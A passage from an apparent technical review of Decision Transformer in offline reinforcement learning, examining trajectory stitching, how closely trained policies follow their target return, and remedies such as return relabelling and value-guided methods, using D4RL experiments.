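Ghugare and colleagues describe stitching as generalisation to states and goals that appear separately in training but never together. In their basic example, one recorded policy travels from state 2 to state 5, and another from state 1 to state 4. Both pass through state 3. A policy that cloned the mixture would sometimes switch routes at state 3 and travel from 2 to 4. No recorded trajectory does this, and collecting more data from these policies would not change that. Ordinary supervised learning should predict well on new examples from the training distribution, but this combination is outside it.

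They also found that most of the start-goal pairs in D4RL's maze tests already occur together in the training data, so a good score there doesn't necessarily require stitching. They built new versions of the mazes in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, with only a small overlap between regions. Both DT and RvS struggled to travel between regions. Ten times as much data hardly improved DT on the point mazes, and adding transformer layers had no effect.

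One of their tasks does use returns. An agent must collect two keys, each worth 1, but each recorded policy collects only one of them. Every successful recording therefore has a return of 1, while the target at test time is 2. As in Zhou and colleagues' two-step game, the data contain the necessary skills but no spread of returns that would link a higher target to combining them.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the problem can remain even when the data include every action in every state. Their proof uses two games, each with two steps and two buttons, left and right. A correct press earns a reward of 1.

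| Game | Correct buttons | Recorded presses |
|---|---|---|
| A | right, then left | left twice, or right twice |
| B | left both times | left then right, or right then left |

In the data from both games, left and right each have a return-to-go of 1 at the first step. At the second step, left has a return-to-go of 1 and right has 0. A learner that receives only states, returns-to-go and actions therefore gets identical data from the two games and must produce the same policy for both. But the best first press is right in game A and left in game B. In at least one game, the policy makes the correct first press at most half the time, so it earns at most 1.5 on average out of a possible 2.

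The missing information is which action earned which reward. Q-learning uses the reward from each step, so it can easily tell the games apart. DT could also tell them apart, because the difference between successive returns-to-go in its history is the reward. This proof therefore doesn't apply to DT.

Zhou and colleagues' proof for DT uses their two-step game and adds the assumption that, on an unfamiliar input, DT mixes the actions it learned for recorded inputs that end in the same state. Given a target of 2, it will then sometimes take the 0-point action. This assumption rules out a network that extrapolates correctly from lower returns, so the proof doesn't show that every DT must fail at stitching. However, a dataset with only one return gives a network little basis for extrapolation.

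### Simulating the missing trajectories

If no recorded trajectory earns the desired return, a learner can try to create one. Zhou and colleagues' method does this explicitly by simulating the behaviour policy and keeping trajectories that earn more than the best recorded one. They tested it in a maze where half of the recorded trajectories take a detour to the goal and the other half start along the direct route but stop partway.

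Their method averaged a return of 91.5, clearly above the best recorded return of 71.8, while DT averaged 57.2 and filtered cloning averaged 54.0. The method still fell well short of the direct route, which is included in a separate dataset for the same maze with a best return of 137.9.

They also used three simulated robot tasks with two phases, such as opening a drawer and then grasping the object inside. Some recorded trajectories attempt only the first phase. Others start with that phase complete and attempt only the second. Only the second phase earns a reward. This setup closely resembles the three-state example. The table compares the results with the product of the two recorded success rates, which is roughly how often a robot should succeed if it imitates the recorded behaviour in each phase.

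| Task | Product of recorded success rates | Behaviour cloning | DT | Simulation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 36% | 7% | 0% | 48% |
| Closed drawer | 42% | 38% | 0% | 51% |
| Blocked drawer | 54% | 61% | 0% | 68% |

On the two drawer tasks, cloning did about as well as this estimate predicts. It has no target, so it must have joined the phases by following the common behaviour, much as RvS did in stitch-easy. DT never succeeded, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either its memory or its return input. The cloned policy was a diffusion model, which can represent several different actions in the same state. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the diffusion model in their own method with a plain network or a transformer, its success on pick and place fell to zero.

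The simulation method may also produce a final policy that relies less on its target. It trains that policy only on simulated trajectories with returns above the old maximum, so the training data no longer includes the low returns.

### Relabelling the returns

Yamagata and colleagues keep the recorded trajectories and change their returns. They first use CQL to estimate $\hat V(s)$, the return-to-go that a good policy could earn from each state. They then work backwards through each trajectory, setting

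$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t,\, \hat V(s_t)\big).$$

If the recorded return from $s_t$ onward is lower than the estimate, the estimate replaces it as the return-to-go. Later mistakes therefore no longer give a good action a low return. CQL's deliberately low estimates should keep the new returns from being too high. The final step is to train an ordinary DT on the relabelled data.

In the three-state example, an accurate estimate gives $\hat V(s_2)=1$. Relabelling therefore gives the trajectories that took $a_1$ in $s_0$ a return-to-go of 1 in that state, while those that took $a_0$ still have 0. This creates the spread of returns that $s_0$ lacked, so a policy without memory can follow a target of 1 through both steps. Relabelling doesn't solve the problem of history, because a policy with full memory still has no example of $a_1$ in $s_2$ after starting from $s_0$.

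The normalised scores on Maze2D were:

| Maze and rewards | DT | Relabelled DT | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umaze, sparse | 31.0 | 57.3 | 94.7 |
| Medium, sparse | 8.2 | 13.3 | 41.8 |
| Large, sparse | 2.3 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| Umaze, dense | −6.8 | 58.6 | 72.7 |
| Medium, dense | 31.5 | 42.3 | 70.9 |
| Large, dense | 45.3 | 62.2 | 90.9 |

This is evidence that DT depends on its target return. Relabelling leaves the states and actions unchanged, so it could not affect DT's score if DT ignored its return input. The 65-point jump on the dense umaze is much too large to be noise from the five training runs.

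It is less clear that the improvement came from stitching. In the sparse-reward mazes, trajectories that never reach the test goal all have a return of 0, including those that head straight towards it. Relabelling can separate the useful trajectories from the rest, which would help even if one recorded trajectory already contained the whole path to the goal.

Discounting caused part of the gap to CQL. CQL gave distant rewards less weight, but the recorded returns were undiscounted, so CQL's estimates were often too low to replace them. When Yamagata and colleagues discounted the returns as well, the scores for the sparse mazes rose to 82.9, 48.5 and 62.0, roughly level with CQL, but they had to choose a different discount for the large maze.

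Another experiment removed the best trajectories from Hopper medium-replay. CQL outperformed the best trajectory that remained, while plain DT never did. With 40 or 50 percent of the trajectories removed, relabelled DT came close to CQL.

Relabelling can lower performance when the value estimates are wrong. In a version of Walker2d medium-replay where the whole return came at the last step, CQL overestimated most states, and relabelling reduced DT's score from 51.6 to 29.6. Making CQL much more conservative raised the score to 46.9.

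### Changing the target or the history during the test

Chen and colleagues introduced DT with a shortest-path example that seems to contradict this. They trained a model on random walks through a graph, with a penalty of 1 per step until the goal, and the model produced optimal paths. They presented this as a way to improve on the data without dynamic programming.

But the model generated a new, high return at each node instead of following one target for the whole path. This resembles asking for 0 in $s_0$ and 1 in $s_2$. Random walks on a small graph may also already include many of the shortest paths, in which case the model would not need to stitch.

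*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) also replaces the user's target with a return predicted separately in each state. This can help once the agent reaches a shared state, but in the three-state example, a prediction based on the recorded returns would be 0 in $s_0$, and the first action would still be a coin flip. The user also can no longer choose the return.

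*Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) varies the length of the history instead. At each step, it estimates the highest return available with different history lengths and uses the length with the highest estimate. If the agent has reached a shared state along a bad trajectory, a shorter history lets it continue along a better one. This addresses why DT failed on stitch-easy, but it can't help an agent in the starting region choose which way to go.

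*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists generated waypoints and hierarchical training as further remedies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still treats difficulty with stitching as DT's central limitation, but notes that this doesn't make DT weak in general.

### Whether networks can stitch by generalising

Ghugare and colleagues add the missing combinations to the training data. They take a recorded state and action, find another trajectory that passes near the original goal, and use a later state from that trajectory as the new goal. This improved both RvS and DT on five of the six maze tasks, and RvS on all four tasks with camera images, including the two-key task. Without a reliable measure of distance between states, the method may join trajectories on opposite sides of a wall.

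Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) try to make the network learn such a measure in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*. They argue that cloning fails on new combinations partly because it doesn't learn similar internal representations for states that are close in time. They add a training objective that encourages this similarity, and it gave competitive results on several tasks that require stitching.

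In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) add an estimated probability of reaching the goal to the policy's inputs. At test time, they supply the highest probability that the data support. Their method beat earlier supervised methods on Ghugare and colleagues' datasets, and it beat related methods on AntMaze.

Their explanatory example assigns a probability of one half to reaching the goal after the correct first action, but no recorded trajectory that took this action reached the goal, so counting recorded outcomes would give zero. The figure of one half already assumes that the agent can switch trajectories, so the network that estimates the probabilities must do the stitching by generalising.

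Bortkiewicz and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that this kind of generalisation is possible. They trained agents to move boxes on a grid and compared temporal-difference with Monte Carlo methods for learning values. Temporal-difference methods, such as Q-learning, update each value estimate using the estimate for the next step, while Monte Carlo methods learn from the outcomes of whole trajectories, as RCSL does.

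In one test, agents that had practised moving boxes only between adjacent quarters of the grid had to move them to the diagonal quarter. With one box, Q-learning succeeded almost every time, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, Q-learning also failed completely. Agents often moved a box too early and ended up in arrangements that never occurred in training.

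In another test, agents trained to move two boxes, with a third already in place, had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods did this well, and larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method.

Adding layers had not helped DT in Ghugare and colleagues' mazes, but Bortkiewicz and colleagues' experiments were different. Their agents collected 500 million steps of their own experience, learned values instead of imitating actions, and received goals instead of target returns. An agent could also complete the three-box test without leaving familiar states.

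## How trained policies respond when the target is changed

Published tests of how Decision Transformer (DT) responds to its target seem to contradict each other. In Chen and colleagues' test on medium-replay data, described earlier, DT matched its targets almost perfectly in HalfCheetah. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that DT hardly responds to its target in HalfCheetah. The two experiments used different datasets and different ranges of targets, which explains most of the contradiction, but the rest looks like a failure of the model.

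### Sweeps, blanked inputs and attention scores

In a target sweep, experimenters run the trained policy many times at each of several targets and plot the achieved return against the target. Perfect return alignment gives a diagonal line. A policy that ignores its target gives a flat line, so any slope beyond noise proves that the policy depends on its target. A flat line is harder to interpret, because the policy's actions may change without affecting the return, or the experimenters may have chosen targets that the data never contained.

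Averaging returns across episodes can also mislead. Suppose a policy trained on medium-expert data performs like the expert in half of its episodes and like the medium agent in the other half. Its average return would match a target midway between the two, even though no single episode came near that target. Yang and Zhang's measure would not detect this, because it averages 30 episodes before comparing them with the target. Tanaka and colleagues define their error on individual episodes, which would make the mismatch visible.

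A cruder test is to replace the returns in the input with zeros at test time. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Decision ConvFormer* with policies trained on hopper-medium. Decision Transformer's score fell only slightly. The score of their own model, which replaces attention with a short convolution (a fixed weighted sum over the current and previous steps), fell by over 40 percent.

Both results are ambiguous. The zeros may disrupt the network because they are an unfamiliar input, or they may act as a target return of zero, so a large drop in score doesn't show how the model uses ordinary targets. If the zeros instead act as missing information, the policy should behave much like behaviour cloning. On hopper-medium, Chen and colleagues scored 67.6 with DT and 63.9 with cloning, so even a DT that followed every target would then lose only about four points.

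Attention scores are the weakest evidence of the three. In a transformer, the output at position $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from input $j$ and the attention scores $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to 1. Tanaka and colleagues averaged the scores in the first layer of a DT trained on ant-medium-replay (Ant is a four-legged body). When the network processed the current state, most of the attention went to states and very little to returns.

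An attention map shows only the scores, but an input's contribution also depends on the length of the vector its score multiplies. A score of 0.02 on a vector of length 50 contributes as much as a score of 1 on a vector of length 1. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which DT lost almost no performance when it used attention parameters learned for a different simulated body, which suggests that the scores are not a reliable guide to which inputs matter.

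On HalfCheetah, they removed the attention module entirely. The average score on medium and medium-replay data was 39.5, compared with 39.8 for the full DT. The return can reach the part of DT that predicts the action only through attention, so this network effectively had no return input. The return therefore adds almost nothing to DT's HalfCheetah score at a high target. Yet in Chen and colleagues' sweep, DT followed lower targets closely on medium-replay data, so measuring the score only at one high target can miss target dependence completely.

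### The datasets, targets and code

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, removed the highest-return trajectories from the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, then tested a wide range of targets. Decision Transformer matched its target only where the dataset had many trajectories with similar returns. It did poorly when the target was a rarer return or was higher than any return left in the data.

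| Study | Data | Targets | DT code | DT's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Medium-replay; Atari games | A wide range, with no numbers in the text | Original | Strong on every task |
| Kim and colleagues | Hopper-medium | Zeros in place of the return | Official, with adjusted settings | Small loss of score |
| Pei and colleagues | Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay, with the best trajectories removed | From low returns to above the best remaining one | Settings from CORL, a library of offline methods | Good only at common returns |
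| Tanaka and colleagues | Medium, medium-replay and medium-expert; four bodies | Seven, from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of each dataset's returns | Official, default settings | Strong to absent, depending on the dataset |
| Yang and Zhang | The same three types; three bodies | Every 100 points from D4RL's random return to its expert return | Official | Almost none in HalfCheetah |

Differences in code are unlikely to explain the main disagreement, since three of the teams started from the official implementation, which the fourth team wrote. Their datasets and target ranges differ much more.

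### What a policy that ignores its target would score

Tanaka and colleagues report the average absolute gap between target and achieved return, on a scale where the lowest of their seven targets is 0 and the highest is 100. The lowest average error a policy can get while ignoring its target is 28.6, by always earning 50, so any lower error is evidence that the policy's return depends on the target. The table lists DT's error first, then that of their own method, Return-Aligned DT.

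| Body | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.2 → 3.5 | 22.0 → 9.2 | 37.3 → 26.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.2 → 1.8 | 17.0 → 10.6 | 36.9 → 36.3 |
| Hopper | 12.2 → 4.4 | 12.9 → 4.8 | 16.3 → 6.5 |
| Walker2d | 8.1 → 4.0 | 17.2 → 11.0 | 23.6 → 10.8 |

DT's error is below 28.6 on ten of the twelve datasets, including hopper-medium, where blanking the return had barely lowered its score. Blanking probably had little effect there because the return adds little to the score, rather than because the policy doesn't respond to its target.

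Another is ant-medium-replay, which Tanaka and colleagues use to show that DT fails. They found that the return-to-go fell almost in a straight line to well below zero for every target, so DT kept collecting reward long after reaching the target. Their appendix describes DT's achieved return on this dataset as constant, but a constant return could not produce an error of 23.2, so DT must respond to the target at least weakly.

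The medium-expert errors are roughly what we would expect from a policy that can only switch between two behaviours. If such a policy earned 0 for targets below the midpoint and 100 for targets above it, its average error would be about 21.

On HalfCheetah, the medium-replay error of 7.2 agrees with Chen and colleagues' near-perfect match, and the medium error of 36.9 agrees with Yang and Zhang's lack of response. So the type of dataset explains part of the contradiction, and the target range explains more of it. Yang and Zhang use D4RL's reference returns for random and expert agents as the endpoints of their range, although they describe these as each dataset's minimum and maximum return. All datasets for the same body therefore share one pair of endpoints. For HalfCheetah, more than half of the targets in this range are higher than any return in the medium or medium-replay data.

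They measure error as the root mean square (the square root of the average squared gap), in normalised points. We can calculate this error for two imaginary policies. The first matches every target up to the best recorded return and stays at that return for higher targets. The second ignores its target and always earns the score that Chen and colleagues reported for DT.

| HalfCheetah data | Perfect up to the best recorded return | Ignores its target | DT | Q-Align DT |
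|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 24 | 30 | 29.2 | 12.4 |
| Medium-replay | 25 | 32 | 30.9 | 17.8 |
| Medium-expert | 1 | 47 | 19.8 | 1.2 |

On medium data, DT looks much like a policy that ignores its target. The medium-replay error is weak evidence about whether DT follows its target. A DT that followed targets perfectly up to its usual score of 36.6, but could not exceed that score, would have an error of 29, only slightly below the 30.9 reported by Yang and Zhang, who developed Q-Align DT. On medium-expert data, DT clearly responds to its target. Its error of 19.8 is close to the error of about 18 that a policy would have if it could only copy the medium agent or the expert and switched between them at the best possible point.

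The range may also explain why two papers report such different errors for Return-Aligned DT on HalfCheetah medium-replay. Tanaka and colleagues report a very small error, but Yang and Zhang report 50.2, far worse than plain DT. If the policy follows its target within the recorded range, an error that large suggests that its return drops to almost nothing when the target is above that range.

### Whether narrow data explains the failures

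Narrow data is a good explanation for why policies trained on the HalfCheetah medium dataset follow their targets poorly, since nearly all of its returns lie close together. Much of the variation probably comes from starting positions and random noise in the actions, and the return is only weakly related to either at any single step. Even Return-Aligned DT, which was built to respond to its target, lowered the error only from 36.9 to 36.3. The same architectures follow their targets well on the more varied medium-replay data.

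The medium datasets for Hopper and HalfCheetah each come from one agent, but returns vary much more in Hopper's. DT's error on Hopper medium is 16.3, not far from its 12.2 on Hopper medium-replay. So the spread of returns is a better guide to DT's error than the number of agents that produced the data.

Ant is the exception. Tanaka and colleagues describe the returns in ant-medium-replay as diverse, yet DT's error on it is three times its error on HalfCheetah medium-replay. In their appendix, they attribute flat responses, including this one, to overfitting to the returns where the data are concentrated. DT may overfit in this way, but the data didn't make that unavoidable, because Return-Aligned DT reached an error of 3.5 using the same trajectories.

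Pei and colleagues' results fit the theory of return coverage, in which the error bound grows as the target gets rarer. Most of Hopper's medium-replay returns are low, so a sweep up to the best return soon reaches sparse data, and removing the best trajectories makes it sparser. Chen and colleagues also don't list Hopper among their near-perfect matches. Walker2d is harder to explain, because its returns are just as lopsided, yet Chen and colleagues reported a near-perfect match for it. The removed trajectories and the different code could each explain the discrepancy.

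Results also vary when the target exceeds the best recorded return. Chen and colleagues found that on the Atari game Seaquest, a high enough target made DT earn more than any recorded episode. When Kim and colleagues raised the target above its usual value on hopper-medium and AntMaze, DT handled the higher targets much worse than their convolutional model did. The data cannot determine the right action for such targets, so these tests mostly measure how a network happens to extrapolate.

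### Why a network may ignore an informative return

Conditioning on the return may reduce training loss only slightly, even when the return determines the right action, and a policy with memory can get much of the same information from its recent history. These are reasons any network may not learn to follow its target, and DT's design adds others.

DT receives the return-to-go as a raw sum, which shrinks as the episode goes on. Suppose one HalfCheetah trajectory earns 5,000 at a steady rate over 1,000 steps and another earns 4,600. Halfway through, their returns-to-go are 2,500 and 2,300. These differ by 200, but each has already fallen by more than ten times that amount. Most of the variation in the return input therefore reflects elapsed time, which DT already receives as the step number. To tell the two trajectories apart, the network has to combine the return with the step number precisely.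 RvS avoids most of this difficulty by using an averaged target.

The return also shares the model's attention with states and actions. With 20 steps of history, DT's input contains 59 tokens (the separate items that a transformer processes), and the latest return is one of them. Tanaka and colleagues argue that because attention scores sum to 1, more attention to states and actions leaves less for returns. The network could compensate by making the return's vector larger, but there is little pressure to do so early in training if states and actions already predict most of the recorded action.

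Kim and colleagues found some evidence that the attention mechanism is to blame. On hopper-medium, they replaced it with a single matrix of weights that the network learned directly. Performance was far better, and the learned weights were concentrated on the most recent steps, whereas DT's had been spread over the whole history. But cutting DT's history from 20 steps to 2 lowered its average score on Hopper from 77.0 to 72.5, so the convolutional model's gains don't come only from removing distracting history. These experiments measured scores, so they don't show that the learned matrix made DT more responsive to its target.

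### Giving the return its own pathway

Return-Aligned DT takes the returns out of the main sequence. States and actions go through ordinary attention, and two further components bring the returns back in. In the first, each state or action attends to the sequence of returns alone. The scores still sum to 1, but now they can go only to returns. (The resulting attention map gives all its weight to returns by construction, so it is no evidence that the policy depends on them.)

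The second component uses the return from the same step to rescale the network's internal vector $x$ for a state or action:

$$x' = (1 + \gamma(g)) \odot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) + \beta(g).$$

LayerNorm standardizes the mean and spread of the entries of $x$, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Small networks compute $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the return-to-go $g$, so changing the return can alter every entry of the vector without the return competing with the states for attention.

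On medium-replay data, the rescaling and the attention to returns each reduce the error when used alone, but the rescaling reduces it more. For Ant, the error was 19 percent of DT's with only the rescaling, 42 percent with only the attention component, and 15 percent with both. For Hopper, the figures in the same order were 59, 93 and 36 percent.

Tanaka and colleagues report average error reductions of 54.9 percent on the simulated bodies and 34.4 percent on Atari in their introduction, but 44.6 and 65.5 percent in their results section. Their table for the simulated bodies implies a reduction of about 45 percent, which supports the figure in the results section. The numbers in the introduction are probably close to the share of the error that remained. The improvement depends heavily on the dataset. Averaged over the four bodies, the error falls by 73 percent on medium-replay, 48 percent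 on medium-expert and 30 percent on medium.

Decoupled DT, the design from Wang and colleagues described earlier, is a simpler version of the same idea. It uses only the latest return to rescale the transformer's output. A single linear layer turns that return into 128 scaling factors and 128 shifts. Adding a second layer lowered the score on hopper-medium from 99.4 to 90.3. Removing the returns from the transformer's input also makes the input a third shorter.

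Wang and colleagues discard the older returns because these add information only about past rewards. They acknowledge that past rewards can matter when they can't be inferred from the observations and actions, or when two states look alike but give very different rewards. In those cases, they would add the reward to the observation.

The biggest gain was on hopper-medium, where DT scored 68.3, DT with its older returns hidden scored 69.1, and Decoupled DT scored 99.4, which is about the level of the best trajectory in the dataset. On halfcheetah-medium, the score rose only from 42.5 to 43.0. We'd expect this pattern if the new pathway made better use of the return, because Hopper's data contain much better trajectories to select and HalfCheetah's don't. But the experiments did not include a version with no return at all, so some of the gain could come from the simpler transformer input.

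Neither design forces the policy to use its target. If the return doesn't help predict actions, training could leave $\gamma$ and $\beta$ constant. The separate pathway makes it easier to learn a relationship already in the data, so these methods are useful for diagnosing plain DT's failures.

### Adding a learned value function

Q-Align DT changes the training objective. Yang and Zhang train a value function $Q$ alongside the policy. At each training step they add a random amount $\delta$ to all the returns in the input, which changes the policy's action from $a$ to $a_\delta$. A higher target should lead to an action of at least equal value, and a lower target to one of at most equal value. If the order is wrong, the loss includes a penalty equal to the gap, $|Q(s,a_\delta) - Q(s,a)|$.

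Suppose a target of 3,000 leads to an action worth 80, and a target of 4,000 leads to one worth 75. The penalty is 5, the drop in value. If the second action were worth 80 or more, there would be no penalty, so a policy that ignores its target satisfies the constraint. The penalty only corrects responses in the wrong direction, and the policy still has to learn from the recorded returns how large its response should be.

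Yang and Zhang also tried rewarding the policy for widening gaps that were already in the right order. Training became unstable, and the score on walker2d-medium fell from 95.1 to 14.3.

The random changes $\delta$ are very large. For HalfCheetah, their standard deviation is 15,000, more than the entire range of targets in the sweep. Q-Align DT therefore regularly trains on targets far outside the data, which ordinary DT never does. This may be why Q-Align DT behaves sensibly when the target is too high.

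The value function also needs continual updating. Yang and Zhang train it on the actions that the policy would take with a somewhat higher target, so that it learns about behaviour better than the average in the data. When they froze it after initial training, the average alignment error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase was at low targets, where the simulated body often fell over in the first few steps.

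With all these parts in place, higher targets made HalfCheetah run faster. The team also took policies trained on medium-expert data and used the target to control running speed in a different task. They first tried 40 candidate targets at each end of the speed range. Q-Align DT scored −142 and DT scored −765, where the best possible score is about 0.

Their theoretical argument is less convincing. It starts from Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for finite data, which they restate as

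$$\text{target} - \text{achieved return} \;\le\; O\!\left(H^2\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta_p)}{N}\right)^{1/4}\right),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies, $N$ is the number of samples and $\delta_p$ is the allowed probability of failure. Requiring the right order leaves fewer candidate policies, so the bound gets smaller. But this version omits the factor $1/\alpha$ for the coverage of the target return, which the full version in their appendix keeps.

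The omission hides the larger effect. With 100 possible targets and 100 actions, the ordering constraint reduces the logarithm of the number of policies by a factor of about 3.4. After taking the fourth root, the bound falls by about a quarter. A target that is ten times rarer raises the bound tenfold. The constraint may well help in practice, but on this theory it can't make up for a lack of coverage. (The count also includes only deterministic policies, which give some actions zero probability and so violate the bound's assumption about log-probabilities.)

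Doctor, the method from Pei and colleagues, uses its value function to choose actions. At each step it samples 300 returns within a small distance of the target and feeds each one to the transformer to get a candidate action. It then takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the target.

The earlier 100-step game, in which a good action earns 1 and a bad action earns 0, shows how this can work. Suppose the target is 50, the value estimates assume the best possible play afterwards, and both actions are always among the candidates. At the first step, the good action has a value of 100 and the bad one 99. The bad action is closer to 50, so the policy takes it, and it does the same for the first 50 steps. With 50 steps left, the good action has a value of 50, and the policy takes it at every remaining step. It finishes with 50, but it gets there by playing badly for half the game and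 perfectly for the other half, rather than moderately well throughout.

Doctor's transformer also trains differently from DT. It learns to fill in returns, states and actions that training hides at random. When recent states and actions are missing, the return may be the best remaining clue to the missing action, so random hiding could counteract the way that memory makes the return redundant. The average gaps between target and achieved return in their ablation are consistent with this:

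| Dataset | Doctor | Without random hiding | Without the value check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 16.2 | 32.3 | 26.2 |
| Hopper medium | 10.4 | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 12.0 | 24.1 | 28.6 |

An existing method that uses similar hiding but no value function also followed its target more closely than DT in their sweeps.

In their test on simulated medical treatment, the policies chose treatments for patients whose disease was partly hidden, with targets of 0.4 and 0.8 times the highest recorded return. DT hardly responded to the change. Doctor earned higher returns at the higher target, but with more adverse events. Recovery in this simulator is partly random, and the recorded clinician always chose the safe treatment with the highest estimated benefit, so many of the high returns may have come from patients who recovered by chance. A return-conditioned policy trained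 on such data may be behaving correctly when it responds weakly to its target.

### Whether a successful remedy shows that the data were sufficient

Return-Aligned DT trains on the same states, actions and returns as DT, with the same kind of loss. When it follows targets that DT misses, the data must have contained enough information for a return-conditioned policy to learn to follow them. The result on ant-medium-replay is therefore strong evidence that plain DT failed because of its architecture. It is slightly weaker evidence about any individual target, because a network can reach a rare return by interpolating between common ones.

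Success with a learned value function supports the conclusion that the dataset is sufficient for learning values, but not necessarily for return-conditioned supervised learning. Q-Align DT and Doctor use the same dataset, but their value functions learn from individual rewards and pass information between trajectories that share states. In the earlier three-state example, a value function could find the right first action, while return-conditioned supervised learning could not find it from the recorded returns.

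HalfCheetah medium is probably a real example of this difference. In Tanaka and colleagues' sweep, a separate pathway for the return made almost no difference. In Yang and Zhang's sweep, Q-Align DT had an error of 12.4. A policy that followed every target perfectly up to 65.3, Q-Align DT's best score, would have an error of about 12. The best trajectory in the dataset scores only 45, so the data contain no examples of what Q-Align DT does for targets above that level. That behaviour must come from the value function and the network's ability to generalise. Without the ordering penalty, the score was 42.8.

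Shuffling the returns among the trajectories before training could separate the two sources. The shuffled returns would carry no information about the actions, so Return-Aligned DT should learn to ignore its target. Q-Align DT might still respond to its target, because its value function learns from the individual rewards and its penalty would still favour better actions at higher targets.

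## Training on only the best or only the worst trajectories

Experimenters can also change the range of returns by discarding part of a dataset. If a policy needs a wide range to learn to follow its target, training it on only the best trajectories should make it respond less to changes in the target. Most published experiments test this only indirectly, because they measure the score at a single high target.

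### Sorting trajectories by return

Bhargava and colleagues ranked the trajectories in D4RL's medium-replay and medium-expert datasets by return. They then trained DT, CQL and behaviour cloning on the best or worst X percent, for various values of X, and averaged the scores over the three simulated bodies and five training runs.

When trained on only the best trajectories, CQL reached its top score with about 5 percent of the data, while DT needed about 20 percent. Adding poorer trajectories never lowered DT's score, but it sometimes lowered CQL's, most visibly as the share of medium-replay data used grew from 20 to 80 percent. Behavior cloning did best on the top 20 to 40 percent and got much worse as more trajectories were added.

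According to the experimenters, the return lets DT tell good trajectories from bad ones. This explanation is plausible, since a policy that ignored its target would have to imitate the poorer trajectories too, as the clone did. But DT also received 20 steps of history, so it may have needed the target only for the first few steps. The same caveat applies to the experiment with added random data.

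DT's peak at 20 percent also doesn't show that it needed a wide range of returns. Experts produced about a third of the trajectories in Hopper's medium-expert data and about half in the data for the other two robots, so the top 20 percent should be almost entirely expert trajectories with similar returns. DT may have needed more examples than CQL. In HalfCheetah medium-replay, 5 percent of the data is only 10 trajectories, and 20 percent is 40.

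On the worst trajectories, DT learned 33 percent faster than CQL from medium-replay data and about equally fast from medium-expert data. The low-return trajectories are far worse in medium-replay than in medium-expert. Even a policy that ignores its target would improve as the dataset gained better trajectories, so improvement alone doesn't show that DT follows its target. The usual targets are also higher than most or all of the returns in a small, low-return subset, so these curves partly measure extrapolation.

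The team repeated the experiment with sparsified rewards, moving each trajectory's whole return to its last step. DT then learned from the best trajectories far more efficiently than CQL. On medium-expert data, CQL learned more from the worst 10 percent of trajectories than from the best 10 percent. The team attributes this to the wider range of returns among the worst. This suggests that a range of returns can help a learner, but it doesn't show whether the range helps a policy follow its target, because CQL has no target.

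### The gap between Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning

On the full datasets with dense rewards, DT's lead over cloning was largest where returns varied most. The table gives DT's score first, then cloning's.

| Body | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42.6, 42.8 | 37.1, 9.8 | 91.7, 43.0 |
| Hopper | 73.0, 64.4 | 89.2, 16.2 | 110.8, 62.2 |
| Walker2d | 75.4, 54.6 | 69.4, 17.8 | 108.5, 38.0 |
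| Average | 63.7, 53.9 | 65.2, 14.6 | 103.6, 47.7 |

The average gap is 10 points on medium, 51 on medium-replay and 56 on medium-expert. On HalfCheetah medium, where nearly all returns are close together, there is no gap.

Any method that picks out good trajectories would produce a similar pattern. A clone imitates the whole mixture, so its score tends to be near the dataset's average. In Hopper medium-replay, where the average trajectory scores 15 and the best scores 99, the clone scored 16 and DT scored 89. A wider range of returns leaves more room to improve on the average, whether a method does so by conditioning on returns or by discarding bad trajectories.

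DT also had a larger network than the clone, with 730,000 parameters to 77,400, and it saw a 20-step history while the clone saw only the current state. The size of the gap depends on the clone's implementation too. With Emmons and colleagues' clone, the gap on Walker2d medium-expert would shrink from 70 points to one.

The transformer alone doesn't seem to explain DT's lead. When Chen and colleagues tried one for their cloning baseline, a plain feed-forward network worked better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that RvS, which uses neither a transformer nor a history, matches DT on most D4RL locomotion datasets, and suggests that conditioning on the return is what matters. (It also says RvS has far fewer parameters, but two hidden layers of 1,024 units need over a million weights, more than this DT has.) These similar scores don't establish that conditioning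 on the return matters, because filtered cloning also scores well without a return input.

In the traffic-light experiment in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, removing the return input slowed the emergency vehicle by 23.7 seconds. Removing the history as well slowed it by another 12.4 seconds in a preliminary test. By these figures, the return accounts for roughly two thirds of DT's advantage over cloning and the history for the rest, though the paper's travel times have the inconsistencies described earlier.

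Bhargava and colleagues avoided both confounds by comparing the same transformer with and without the return. Including the return helped greatly on Robomimic's machine-generated data but made little difference on demonstrations from several operators of varying skill. On these demonstrations, success rates with and without the return were both 100 percent for lifting a block, 95.3 and 93.3 percent for moving a can, 21.3 and 18.7 percent for a harder task called Square, and both zero for the longest task. The return input was the same for all of the operators' demonstrations, so it could not help DT distinguish good ones from clumsy ones.

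### Keeping only the top 10 percent

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether DT needs the low-return trajectories. Using sparsified versions of the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, they trained one DT on all the trajectories, and another DT and a feed-forward clone on only the top 10 percent by return. The table gives average scores and standard deviations across five seeds.

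| Datasets | DT, all data | DT, top 10% | Cloning, top 10% |
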